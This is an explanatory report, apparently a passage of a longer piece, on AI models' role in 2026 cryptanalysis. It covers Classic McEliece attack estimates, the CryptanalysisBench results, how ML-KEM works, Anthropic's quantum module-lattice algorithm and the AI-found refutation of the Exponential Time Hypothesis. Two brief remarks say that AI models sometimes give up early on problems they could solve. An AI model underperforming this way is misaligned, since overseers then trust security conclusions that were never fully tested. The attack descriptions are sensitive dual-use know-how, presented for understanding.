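| Apon, on Vedenev's first version | Recovers the private key | Over 2^1500 (largest parameters) |

Both Saarinen's estimates and Vedenev's revised ones are below the levels NIST set for schemes of this kind. They depend on unproved assumptions and leave out the time needed to move data in and out of memory. Even if Vedenev's lowest figure is right and moving data takes no time, a million machines each performing a trillion bit operations per second would need about 39 years.

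Experiments support the general approach, but only on keys far smaller than Classic McEliece's. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) published smaller McEliece keys as challenges, and Vedenev has solved three of them. *Beyond LWE*, an October 2026 survey, states that nobody has recovered a key of any size Classic McEliece uses.

In 2021, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) named Classic McEliece as one of the two "most conservative choices", according to a list of endorsements on *The McEliece cryptosystem*. It still recommended the scheme in early 2026, but by October it was advising against new deployments, Ivezic (2026) reported in *Classic McEliece*.

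AI played a smaller part here than in the attack on HAWK. Ghoshal and colleagues state that their main results came from human trial and error, while they were trying and failing to build a tool for private database searches. OpenAI's Codex then checked the results, made the attack more efficient, drafted some of the proofs and wrote the code for experiments. So AI probably lowered the estimate of the computation the attack needs and sped up the paper, but people had the idea that changed the scheme's standing.

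### CryptanalysisBench and MiniMax's claims

The attacks on HAWK and Classic McEliece became news because they succeeded. CryptanalysisBench gives a broader view of what AI models can do because it gives them the same set of tasks and counts failures as well as successes. Anthropic built it with researchers from ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin, and most of its tasks come from four NIST competitions.

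Tier 1 contains 49 schemes with known practical attacks, so a model can succeed by recalling or reconstructing published work. Tier 2 contains 135 publicly reviewed schemes with no known practical attack. The remaining seven tasks are a challenge set of schemes strong enough for real use. A convincing written argument does not count as a successful attack, so a model must write a program that achieves a definite result, such as recovering a secret key, within fixed limits on data and computation.

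Fluri and colleagues tested three Claude models, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight GLM-5.2. The models solved a large majority of Tier 1, and their failures came more often from faulty code than from faulty analysis. They did far worse on Tier 2 but produced some new attacks, including the one on SpoC and another on KINDI, a lattice-based encryption scheme. Claude Mythos 5 recovered KINDI's key by using differences in how the scheme's software reacted to certain altered messages. In the process it exposed a mistake in KINDI's published security proof. Fluri and colleagues consider that Tier 2 and the challenge set still leave models a lot of room to improve.

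On 20 November 2026 the Chinese AI company MiniMax announced that an internal model had gone further on Tier 2. By the company's own account, the model found collisions in Waterfall-256, a hash function that had competed to become a US standard, in 0.045 seconds. It also broke LOCKER and ROLLO-I, two post-quantum encryption schemes that use a different kind of error-correcting code from McEliece's. For LOCKER, it shrank the table needed for the main calculation from 42 petabytes to 58 megabytes and recovered the shared secret in two seconds. For ROLLO-I, it computed a working private key from the public key in about six seconds.

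MiniMax also lists more than a dozen results that exploit mistakes in the schemes' sample software. In the signature scheme DRS, for instance, a programmer typed one "&" instead of two, and the model used the error to forge signatures. Errors like this would matter to anyone who used the software, but they can be corrected without changing the scheme itself. A high Tier 2 score therefore doesn't by itself measure a model's ability to break the mathematics behind cryptographic schemes.

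MiniMax announced that its model had solved dozens of public cryptographic challenges, including 94 of the TII McEliece keys, and outside researchers have confirmed part of this. The method searches for encoded messages that contain as few ones as possible. Each of these messages satisfies quadratic equations that depend on the secret code. With tens of thousands of such messages, an attacker can use linear algebra to recover the equations and then the code.

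Three days after the announcement, *Packing Stern into L2* (Chai and Fan, 2026) presented a version of the method that runs on graphics chips. Chai and Fan recovered five keys, and the official checking program accepted all of them. They recovered one in 19 minutes on eight graphics chips, for about $4.30. MiniMax had taken 57 minutes to recover the same key on a cluster with thousands of processor cores.

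The hardest of Chai and Fan's five keys has 153 redundant bits and took about 200 hours of chip time. The smallest Classic McEliece keys have 768 redundant bits, and they say their results don't show a practical attack on keys of that size. Chai and Fan did not test MiniMax's claims about LOCKER, ROLLO-I or Waterfall-256.

### How far checkable success can take AI

AI Frontiers argues that code-breaking suits AI training because a recovered key proves success, so the developer doesn't need an expert to mark the work. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, show that the same property helps even without further training. Their AI agents generate large numbers of ideas for attacks, nearly all of them bad, and exact tests discard the failures before a person looks at the rest. They report breaking eight published constructions this way, including a voting protocol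 in which a coerced voter could no longer hide how they had voted.

A researcher who wasn't a lattice specialist could trust the HAWK attack after a quick check, because the program forged signatures that the official software accepted. Nobody can run the whole attack on seven-round AES, so checking that result took far longer.

Attacks on full-size schemes usually can't be run, so they don't provide this clear signal. A developer can train a model on weakened versions and hope that its methods carry over. Sometimes they will, since the symmetry in HAWK-256 also exists in the larger versions. But the McEliece estimates show that scaling up can be very uncertain. Specialists who could test the method on small codes still disagreed by a factor of more than 2^1000 about how much computation it would need on large ones. A model rewarded for plausible estimates of computation could learn to make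 the same kind of mistake that Ling's group made and that appeared in Vedenev's first version.

Sceptics can also reply that the schemes broken so far were easy targets because they had been poorly examined, and that AI has little to offer against the schemes that matter. SIKE was 11 years old and HAWK less than four, and the HAWK keys that Anthropic recovered were deliberately weak. KINDI and LOCKER dropped out of NIST's competition early, after which few people had any reason to study them. Olejnik and Naskrecki add that all the failures they found were in what designers had built on top of a hard problem, not in the problem itself.

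Classic McEliece is a good test of this reply because its core design is 48 years old and it was known as the cautious choice. The reply holds up in one respect, since nobody has recovered a key of a size in use. But the scheme's age was a poor guide to how far its estimated security could fall. In June its designers were dismissing an attack that would take 2^610 operations, and by mid-September Saarinen estimated that an attack on the same parameters would take 2^127.

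The scheme's hidden structure had also received less scrutiny than its age suggests. According to *Beyond LWE*, attacks on that structure advanced further between 2024 and October 2026 than in the previous four decades. Most of the earlier effort had gone into the guessing method, which treats the code as random and so doesn't test whether an attacker could uncover the structure.

AI makes that kind of neglect cheaper to correct. Before approving each finalist, a standards body could commission a similar search for attacks on it for about $100,000, which is what the HAWK attack cost. A failed search would be weak evidence of safety, because today's models stop working on some problems too early and the next generation may find an attack. Users can also avoid relying on any single scheme. Mullvad VPN, for example, combines Classic McEliece with ML-KEM by default.

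## ML-KEM and the lattice problems behind it

ML-KEM is by far the most widely used of the schemes designed to withstand quantum computers. NIST published it in 2024 as a standard for agreeing on keys, together with ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. By late October 2025, post-quantum encryption protected most human traffic through Cloudflare's network, according to the company's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025). Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that ML-KEM now protects about 70 percent of browser traffic on that network. Both ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on the difficulty of solving equations that contain small errors.

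### Learning with errors

Suppose the secret is a pair of numbers, *x* = 2 and *y* = 3, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder on division by 101. Two exact equations give the secret away:

- 14*x* + 5*y* = 43
- 23*x* + 9*y* = 73

Nine times the first minus five times the second is 11*x* = 22, so *x* is 2, and *y* must then be 3.

Adding an error of 1 to the first right-hand side and subtracting 1 from the second makes them 44 and 72. The same step now gives 11*x* = 36, with a total error of 14, because it multiplies the two errors by 9 and 5. Since the arithmetic uses remainders and 11 × 40 = 440 = 4 × 101 + 36, the solution is *x* = 40 and *y* = 18, which is far from the secret.

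The learning with errors problem is to find the secret from such equations. It is easy with two unknowns, because an attacker can try all 10,201 pairs and keep the one that comes within 1 of every right-hand side. Four equations are nearly always enough to rule out every wrong pair. ML-KEM has between 512 and 1,024 unknowns and uses remainders after division by 3329. In its smallest version, each unknown lies between −3 and 3, which still leaves 7^512 possible secrets.

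The problem can also be stated in terms of lattices. Each possible secret gives a list of exact right-hand sides. These lists, together with all lists that differ from them by multiples of 101, form a lattice. The published list lies close to one lattice point because the errors are small. An attacker who finds that point can work out the secret, but nobody knows a fast way to find it in several hundred dimensions.

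### How two computers agree on a key

A version with one unknown shows how ML-KEM works. It again uses remainders on division by 101.

1. The browser picks a small secret, 2, and a small error, 1. It sends the server a random number, 37, and the result of 37 × 2 + 1, which is 75.
2. The server picks a small number of its own, 3, and two errors, −1 and 1. It calculates 37 × 3 − 1 = 110, which leaves 9, and 75 × 3 + 1 = 226, which leaves 24. To send the bit 1, it adds 50, about half of 101, to the second number. It sends 9 and 74.
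3. The browser subtracts 2 × 9 from 74 and gets 56. This is close to 50, so the bit is 1. If the server had sent a 0, the browser would have got 6, which is close to 0.

The product 37 × 2 × 3 appears in both terms of the subtraction and cancels, leaving only the bit and a small error. An eavesdropper sees 37, 75, 9 and 74 but needs one of the small secrets to cancel the product.

ML-KEM sends 256 random bits at once in this way, and both sides hash them to get the shared key. A bit flips if the errors add up to more than a quarter of the modulus, which happens less than once in 2^138 exchanges. The server derives its small numbers from the 256 bits, so the browser can repeat the encryption and reject any message that doesn't match. Without this check, an attacker could send altered messages and learn about the secret from the browser's reactions. The main disadvantage of ML-KEM is size.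 The middle version, ML-KEM-768, exchanges 2,272 bytes where a modern elliptic-curve scheme needs 64 (Patton and Schwabe, 2025, *Prepping for post-quantum*).

ML-DSA uses similar equations to sign messages. The public key is a random matrix *A* and the list *t* = *As* + *e*, where *s* and *e* are small and secret. To sign, the owner picks a random list *y* and hashes the leading digits of *Ay* together with the message to get a number *c*. The signature is *c* and *z* = *y* + *cs*. If *z* would reveal something about *s*, the owner discards it and starts again. To check the signature, anyone can calculate *Az* − *ct*, which equals *Ay* − *ce*. Since *ce* is small, the leading digits match those of *Ay*, and hashing them with the message gives *c* again.

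### What module structure adds

In plain learning with errors, every coefficient is an independent random number, so 512 equations with 512 unknowns need 262,144 random coefficients. The smallest version of ML-KEM needs only 1,024, arranged as four polynomials with 256 coefficients each. The computer multiplies polynomials as usual and then replaces *X*^256 with −1 wherever it occurs.

With the simpler rule *X*² = −1, the product of 14 + 5*X* and *x* + *yX* is

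(14*x* − 5*y*) + (5*x* + 14*y*)*X*.

Two equations now use the numbers 14 and 5 as coefficients. The second has them in a different order, with one sign changed. Reusing coefficients in this way makes ML-KEM faster and its keys and messages much smaller.

Each polynomial has 256 coefficients, and this number is the ring degree *n*. The number of polynomials in the secret is the rank *k*, which is 2, 3 or 4 depending on the version of ML-KEM. Cryptographers call the problem Module-LWE, or Ring-LWE when the rank is one, and they call the corresponding lattices module lattices.

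This structure might help an attacker because it gives the lattice a symmetry. Multiplying a lattice point by *X* shifts its coordinates and changes some signs, which produces another lattice point of the same length. A random lattice has no such symmetry. Claude's attack on HAWK began with symmetries of a similar number system. An attacker can also use results from number theory that don't apply to random lattices. According to *Beyond LWE*, quantum algorithms already exploit the structure of ideal lattices, the rank-one case, but the vectors they find are too long to threaten real schemes.

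Random instances of Module-LWE are provably as hard as the worst cases of certain lattice problems. But those problems also involve structured lattices, so the proofs offer no protection if the structure itself is the weakness. Raising the rank doesn't remove the concern either. *Beyond LWE* describes a method by Martin Albrecht and Amit Deo that converts a Module-LWE problem of any rank into a Ring-LWE problem with a larger modulus and more noise.

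### The best earlier attacks

The best attacks known before November 2026 ignore the structure and look for short vectors in the lattice. The lattice for the smallest version of ML-KEM has about 1,000 dimensions, but the attacker can work on blocks of about 400 at a time.

Within each block, the attacker uses a sieve. *An Improved Quantum Algorithm for 3-Tuple Lattice Sieving* (Engelberts, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes sieves as the fastest known kind of method. A basic sieve starts with a huge list of long lattice vectors. The difference of two lattice vectors is also a lattice vector, and if the two point in nearly the same direction, it is shorter than either. The sieve replaces the list with these shorter vectors and repeats until they are short enough. In 400 dimensions, this takes a list of about 2^83 vectors and about 2^117 steps.

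The designers of Kyber, the proposal that became ML-KEM, converted such figures into logic gates:

| Version | Rank *k* | Unknowns | Gates for the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 2 | 512 | 2^151 |
| ML-KEM-768 | 3 | 768 | 2^215 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 4 | 1,024 | 2^287 |

They warned that gaps in the analysis could raise or lower the first figure by a factor of up to 2^16. A quantum computer speeds up the sieve only modestly, from 2^117 steps to about 2^103.

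### Two quantum claims that failed

In April 2024, Chen claimed in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* that a quantum computer could solve learning with errors in polynomial time when the noise is small enough compared with the modulus. Together with earlier work by Regev, the claim implied fast approximate solutions to hard problems on every lattice. No one had previously known even a sub-exponential quantum algorithm for those approximations. ML-KEM has too much noise for Chen's method, but a modest improvement to the method might have been enough to break it.

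Schneier (2024) cautioned in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* that Chen's paper had not been peer reviewed. He quoted a comment that earlier algorithms of this kind had turned out to be wrong or to work only in simple special cases. Eight days after the date on the paper, Hongxun Wu and, independently, Thomas Vidick found a mistake in the ninth step, which was supposed to extract equations for the secret from a quantum state. Chen confirmed the mistake and said he didn't know how to fix it. No quantum computer could have tested the algorithm, so people had to find the mistake by reading the proof.

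Experts refuted another claim in August 2026. Daniel Simon had announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which involves finding a number hidden in a collection of quantum states. A fast solution would also solve some lattice problems. By 15 August, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had proved that the algorithm could not work. It discards most of the information it would need, so no correction to Simon's proof could make it work.

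Some weaker results have held up. *Cyclotomic Cosets* (2026) presents a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for a version of learning with errors whose equations come as quantum states. The algorithm needs far more of these states than an attacker could make from ordinary equations, so it doesn't affect real schemes.

### Anthropic's quantum algorithm

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on results found by unreleased Claude models. The most important gives a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for certain module-lattice problems, including some versions of Module-LWE. One researcher who had reviewed it told NPR that it was a surprise "as a theoretical matter" (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

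The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, published an assessment the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, leaving out less important factors, as

*n*^(poly(*k*) log *n*),

where poly(*k*) stands for some polynomial in the rank. If the rank stays fixed and the degree *n* grows, this eventually becomes far smaller than the exponential cost of a sieve.

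An attack that is eventually faster can be slower at smaller *n*. Suppose, with invented constants, that the new attack took *n*^(10 log2 *n*) operations and the old one took 2^(*n*/2). At *n* = 256, log2 *n* is 8, so the new attack would take 256^80 = 2^640 operations and the old one 2^128.

| Degree *n* | New attack (invented constants) | Old attack (invented constants) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^640 | 2^128 |
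| 1,024 | 2^1000 | 2^512 |
| 2,560 | 2^1282 | 2^1280 |
| 4,096 | 2^1440 | 2^2048 |
| 65,536 | 2^2560 | 2^32768 |

With these constants, the new attack would have an advantage only above a degree of about 2,560. ML-KEM and ML-DSA stay below that degree because they keep *n* at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising *k*.

Raising the rank makes the new attack less competitive if poly(*k*) grows faster than *k*. If it were *k*², again only for illustration, going from rank 2 to rank 4 would quadruple the new attack's exponent. The exponent of the older attacks doesn't quite double, rising from 151 to 287.

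The new attack needs even more operations than the one in the invented example. CIRG states that 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of either standard, even on assumptions that favour the attacker. It calls the attack "galactic", a term for algorithms that outperform others only on inputs too large ever to occur. NPR reported 2^1000 as the number of qubits, but CIRG's figure refers to operations. According to Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* (2026), Cloudflare's own analysis found that the attack would be far slower than existing ones and would need more resources than our galaxy contains.

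CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether it will then take fewer operations than the older attacks on real keys. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, told followers that "history points to large constants melting", as The Block reported. To match the sieve on ML-KEM-512, researchers would have to reduce the attack from more than 2^1000 operations to around 2^150. By comparison, the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 has fallen by a factor of only about 900 since 2019. The estimates for Classic McEliece are a more worrying precedent, because they fell much further within about three months.

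Schemes for computing on encrypted data may be more vulnerable to improvements in the new attack. They often use rank one and degrees of 32,768 or more, and this larger size favours the attack. Anthropic says the attack offers an advantage only at key sizes far beyond any in use, but Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin has called for alternatives to lattices for such schemes, at least as a backup.

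### The other three papers

Anthropic says that the other three papers increase its confidence in unstructured lattices. According to MeriTalk, the four papers show how solving one lattice problem can help solve another, and refine estimates of how well existing techniques work. Such links can support a scheme's security, because an attack on the scheme is less likely to exist if any such attack would also solve a problem that experts have failed to solve for decades.

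Anthropic also told CIRG that it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better way for ordinary computers to attack mainstream lattice schemes. CIRG treats this as meaningful evidence that unstructured schemes can withstand quantum computers. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard Claude tried, since AI models sometimes give up on problems they could solve. CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which schemes resisted and how much effort they put into each. It also notes that some slightly faster attacks on structured lattices by ordinary computers are a separate result, based on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

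Removing the structure makes a scheme slower and its messages longer. FrodoKEM, the best-known unstructured alternative, exchanges about 19,300 bytes in its smallest version, roughly 12 times as many as ML-KEM-512.

### What a computer checked and what people had not

Anthropic published its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. This should rule out a faulty step like the one in Chen's algorithm. But Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement as written in Lean, so someone still has to compare that statement with the claim in the paper. If the Lean version defined the running time too loosely, for example, or assumed less noise than the paper, the paper's claim could be false even though the proof was valid.

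Martin reported on 1 December that only AI models had made this comparison and that no independent mathematicians had yet checked the proofs. CIRG's members had received drafts two weeks earlier, but the group called its assessment initial. The group also used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it would need. Findings like this are also hard to verify because the machines they target don't exist, according to Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

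An error in the main paper would remove the new reason to doubt structured lattices, but it wouldn't make ML-KEM any safer than people had believed. The estimate of how much computation the attack needs matters more to users, and it would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 2^800 for the new attack to match the old ones.

### Recommendations and the handling of the announcement

CIRG recommends that organisations continue to move to post-quantum schemes, because breaking RSA and elliptic curves would take a far smaller quantum computer than the new attack requires. It advises them to choose the highest security level their systems can support, combine schemes that rely on different mathematics, and make each scheme easy to replace. It also wants NIST to standardise a wider range of public-key schemes, even if some are less efficient. NIST has already chosen HQC, which doesn't use lattices,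 as a backup (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*).

Web connections usually pair ML-KEM with an elliptic curve, which protects them if someone finds a way to break ML-KEM on an ordinary computer. The curve wouldn't help against an attack like Anthropic's, because any quantum computer able to run that attack could also break the curve. Pairing ML-KEM with HQC or Classic McEliece would protect against such an attack, although the new estimates for Classic McEliece make it less reassuring than it was.

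On 2 December the NSA and two other US government bodies urged operators of national security systems to start the transition immediately. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* that their advisory mentioned discoveries by AI companies that affect some cryptography in use. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, endorsed the advice the same evening. The government cited the cost of delay and the risk to sensitive information, and agreed with Anthropic that the new result had no practical effect on security.

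The way the news came out drew more criticism than the research did. Anthropic shared its drafts on 16 November and published on 30 November, and in between, rumours spread that AI had broken RSA. On 29 November Anthropic's Steve Weis added to the speculation by linking to CIRG's new website without explanation. He then said that the group was independent and that his post was not an announcement, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused undue panic online and in boardrooms. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to people like him to reassure the public.

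Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a lattice specialist at MIT, told NPR that companies with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography, because only such attempts can make people trust it more. The two weeks of private review also helped, because they let CIRG publish its cost estimate on the same day as the papers. But Anthropic could have said during the review that no system in use was at risk, without revealing anything about the method.

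## The Exponential Time Hypothesis and whether all encryption could fail at once

Each attack described so far exploits features of one scheme or family of schemes. A fast enough method for 3-SAT, a general problem about logical formulas, would threaten every practical cipher at once, because anyone can write the search for a cipher's key as a 3-SAT formula. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their AI models had found faster methods for 3-SAT than most experts had thought possible.

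### 3-SAT and the hypothesis

A 3-SAT formula has variables that are each true or false, and clauses with up to three entries. A setting of the variables satisfies the formula if every clause contains at least one true entry. A small example is

(*a* or *b* or *c*) and (not *a* or not *b* or *c*) and (not *a* or *b* or not *c*).

Three variables have eight possible settings, and each of these clauses rules out one. The first rules out making all three false, the second rules out *a* and *b* true with *c* false, and the third rules out *a* and *c* true with *b* false. Five settings remain, so the formula has a solution. If the other five possible clauses were added, no setting would satisfy the formula.

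A problem with *n* variables has 2^*n* possible settings, and methods faster than trying them all have existed for decades. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that the best deterministic method before October took about 2^(0.409*n*) steps. For 100 variables, that is about 2^41 steps instead of 2^100.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that such improvements must stop somewhere. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), in the original form given in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), states that there is a constant *c* > 0 such that no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT in time

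2^(*cn*) × *L*^O(1),

where *L* is the length of the formula and the second factor stands for any fixed power of *L*. The constant could be tiny. Reducing 0.409 to 0.1, or even to 0.001, would not contradict the hypothesis. To refute it, someone must show that 3-SAT has a fast enough algorithm for every *c*, however small. A single algorithm is enough if its exponent shrinks towards zero as a fraction of *n*, which makes its running time sub-exponential.

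### What researchers built on it

Researchers used ETH to show that other problems are hard. One is 3-colouring, which means colouring the points of a network with three colours so that linked points differ. A standard conversion turns a formula with *s* variables and clauses in total into a network with at most a fixed multiple of *s* points. If a formula has too many clauses, another technique can reduce them first. A sub-exponential method for 3-colouring would therefore give one for 3-SAT, so if ETH holds, 3-colouring has no sub-exponential method.

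Turning a formula into a map with no crossing lines is less compact and takes about *s*² points, so for round trips on such maps, ETH rules out only methods whose exponent grows more slowly than √*n*. According to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers relied on the hypothesis.

The evidence for ETH was that every known technique for solving satisfiability still took exponential time. Lecture notes from MIT CSAIL present the best satisfiability algorithms to explain why people believe the conjecture. But Ryan Williams of MIT, a leading researcher in the field, had long doubted ETH in public, and he told AFP that he felt "vindicated" in an interview that The Standard published as *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

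### The two algorithms

Anthropic's announcement came a few hours after OpenAI's. GeekWeek reports that both companies' models had reached their proofs on the same day, 16 October, and that three researchers then spent ten days making OpenAI's readable. Both algorithms count all the settings that satisfy a formula, which also answers whether there are any. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the same running time for both:

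2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*).

The O notation omits a constant factor in the exponent. √log *n* eventually grows faster than log log *n*, so the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n*.

Majdoddin explains that Anthropic's algorithm divides the clauses into groups and makes a table for each group, showing which values of its variables satisfy its clauses. A variable that occurs in several groups has a copy in each, and the copies must agree. The number of solutions is the number of combinations of table entries in which all the copies agree. There are too many combinations to try one by one.

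The algorithm therefore rewrites the agreement tests as a sum of simpler terms, some with minus signs, that add up to exactly the right answer. It arranges the groups in a square grid. For each term, it merges either the rows or the columns into larger groups, whichever takes less computation, so that 100 groups become 10. The result is a smaller problem of the same kind, and the algorithm repeats the procedure on it.

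Each extra level of this procedure divides the exponent by about √2, but it also squares the number of groups needed at the start. With an invented starting point of 16 groups, the figures would be:

| Extra levels | Groups needed | Exponent, compared with trying everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1 |
| 1 | 256 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 65,536 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4.3 × 10^9 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.25 |

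At each level, the logarithm of the number of groups doubles and the exponent falls by a factor of √2. The exponent is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of that logarithm, which is why √log *n* appears in the running time. A formula can't have more groups than clauses, so only enormous formulas allow many levels.

### The sizes at which they would help

Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated how large a formula must be before OpenAI's algorithm does anything cleverer than try every setting. The version in the paper's main text tries every setting whenever a formula has fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. The version in an appendix, which achieves the stated running time, does the same for formulas with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

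Anthropic's algorithm also helps only on inputs too large to write down. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, Majdoddin finds that its proven bound beats the best earlier counting methods only above about 2^33858 clauses. He lowers this threshold to about 2^420, but for general formulas his best estimate is 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables. He wrote the preprint with Claude, which is a reason for some caution, though his model reproduces one figure that Szeider calculated separately.

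Even ideal constants would not make the running time useful. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the new bound would drop below 2^(0.409*n*) only at about 2^470 variables. Majdoddin also argues that no algorithm built on the same grid method can help with general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, so a usable algorithm would need another new idea.

### How far people have checked the proofs

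Both companies published versions of their proofs in Lean. OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than its paper, with (log log *n*)² in place of log log *n*, according to Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026). Either bound is enough to refute ETH. Szeider found that OpenAI's Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, but he did not judge the proof.

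Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams are helping to organise an independent review. GeekWeek reported that no person had gone through either proof in full when the companies announced their results. In papers written in November, Brunner and colleagues state that ETH is false, without citing a verdict from the review, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) says only that the companies "claim to refute" it. Even without a verdict, two machine-checked proofs from competing companies make an error in the main result unlikely.

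### What changed in complexity theory

Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara said that around 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. Brunner and colleagues think that most of the field's results will survive with small changes. They propose going back to a weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. It rules out running times whose exponent is a fixed power of *n* below one, such as 2^(*n*^0.99). The new algorithms don't contradict it, because *n* log log *n* / √log *n* eventually exceeds every such power. If the older conjecture holds, there is still no method for finding round trips on maps without crossings whose exponent grows as *n*^0.49.

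Some impossibility results that relied on ETH have been overturned. Cluster Editing asks whether adding or removing at most *k* links can split a network into separate groups whose members are all linked to each other. Researchers had used ETH to rule out any method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *k*. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) now derives such a method from the new 3-SAT algorithms.

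The speed-up doesn't carry over to every problem. If a solution must form a single connected network, a natural translation into 3-SAT uses about *n* log *n* variables. The extra factor of log *n* outweighs the √log *n* that the new algorithms save.

### Why this does not show that P = NP

A proof that P equals NP needs a polynomial running time, and the new algorithms are far from that. For *n* = 1,000,000, *n*³ is about 2^60, while 2^√*n* is 2^1000. The new running time is far larger than even 2^√*n* when *n* is large.

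Brunner and colleagues list some of the steps that would have to come in between. Someone could first find an algorithm whose exponent is a smaller power of *n*, such as *n*^0.9. The power might then fall to zero, and after that the running time might become quasi-polynomial. Only a further improvement, to polynomial time, would show that P equals NP. Each of these steps would be a much bigger advance than the one announced in October.

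### Why it does not break ciphers

General methods for 3-SAT are a poor way to attack a cipher of fixed size. One AES-128 encryption produces 1,280 new bits in its S-boxes, so a direct translation into a formula needs more than a thousand variables. With 1,280 variables, the best earlier 3-SAT method would take about 2^524 steps, while trying every key takes 2^128. Key search is faster because only 128 of the bits are free to vary, and the general method doesn't use this fact. To beat key search on a formula of this size, a general method would need an exponent below *n*/10, where *n* is the number of variables. OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search at this size.

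Even if ETH were true, it would not guarantee that a cipher is secure, because it concerns only worst-case hardness. A cipher can also be strong even though ETH is probably false. Impagliazzo told AFP that the current result is no threat to security, but that future extensions might require stronger encryption.

The refutation has already had one theoretical effect on cryptography. CIRG mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's result and run on ordinary computers in slightly sub-exponential time, whereas a sieve takes exponential time. CIRG doesn't give a detailed running time or a key size at which the new attacks would be faster than a sieve. If the attacks use the 3-SAT algorithm as a step, it can't speed them up until the formulas reach Szeider's threshold, and no ML-KEM key comes near that threshold.

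### How much expert agreement is worth

Most specialists were probably wrong to believe ETH's very precise claim that the exponent could never fall below some fixed fraction of *n*. But the new algorithms get below every such fraction only for formulas too large for any physical computer to handle. The specialists' error would therefore not have misled anyone who relied on their judgement to predict whether a large, difficult formula could be solved in practice.

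A cipher's security is also a precise claim about one key size, and that claim can fail even if the attack's exponent still grows in proportion to the key length. Halving the exponent would leave ETH intact but could break a scheme with 128 bits of security. Agreement that a problem is "exponentially hard" is therefore weak evidence for a particular number of bits. Attempts to break the actual scheme, and versions of it with fewer rounds or smaller keys, are better evidence.

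Belief in ETH rested on the failure of the techniques that people had tried over 27 years, and models from two companies then found proofs that went beyond those techniques on the same day. One such proof might have been luck, but two suggest that the result was within reach of the best AI systems of that autumn. If so, other conjectures supported only by people's failure to disprove them deserve less confidence than before. Williams's open dissent was a separate warning, because it showed that the specialists who knew the problem best did not all agree.

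### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995, before he proposed ETH, Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, depending on the answers to unsolved questions about computational hardness. These worlds show how much encryption could fail at once.

| World | What is true there | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | The one-time pad |
| Heuristica | NP has hard problems, but random instances are easy | The one-time pad |
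| Pessiland | Some random instances are hard, but one-way functions don't exist | The one-time pad |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Secret-key encryption, hash functions and digital signatures as well |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | All the main kinds of encryption |

In Heuristica, hard puzzles exist, but finding one is also hard, so nobody could produce them reliably enough to protect messages. In Pessiland, people can easily generate hard puzzles, but not together with their solutions, so the intended receiver would have as much trouble solving them as an eavesdropper. The one-time pad would stay secure in all of these worlds because Shannon's proof doesn't depend on anything being hard to compute.

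AI Frontiers reports a broad consensus that we don't live in any of the first three worlds. There are so many ways to scramble data that it would be surprising if all of them could be undone. The refutation of ETH doesn't settle which world we live in, because a slightly sub-exponential algorithm for 3-SAT could exist in any of the five.

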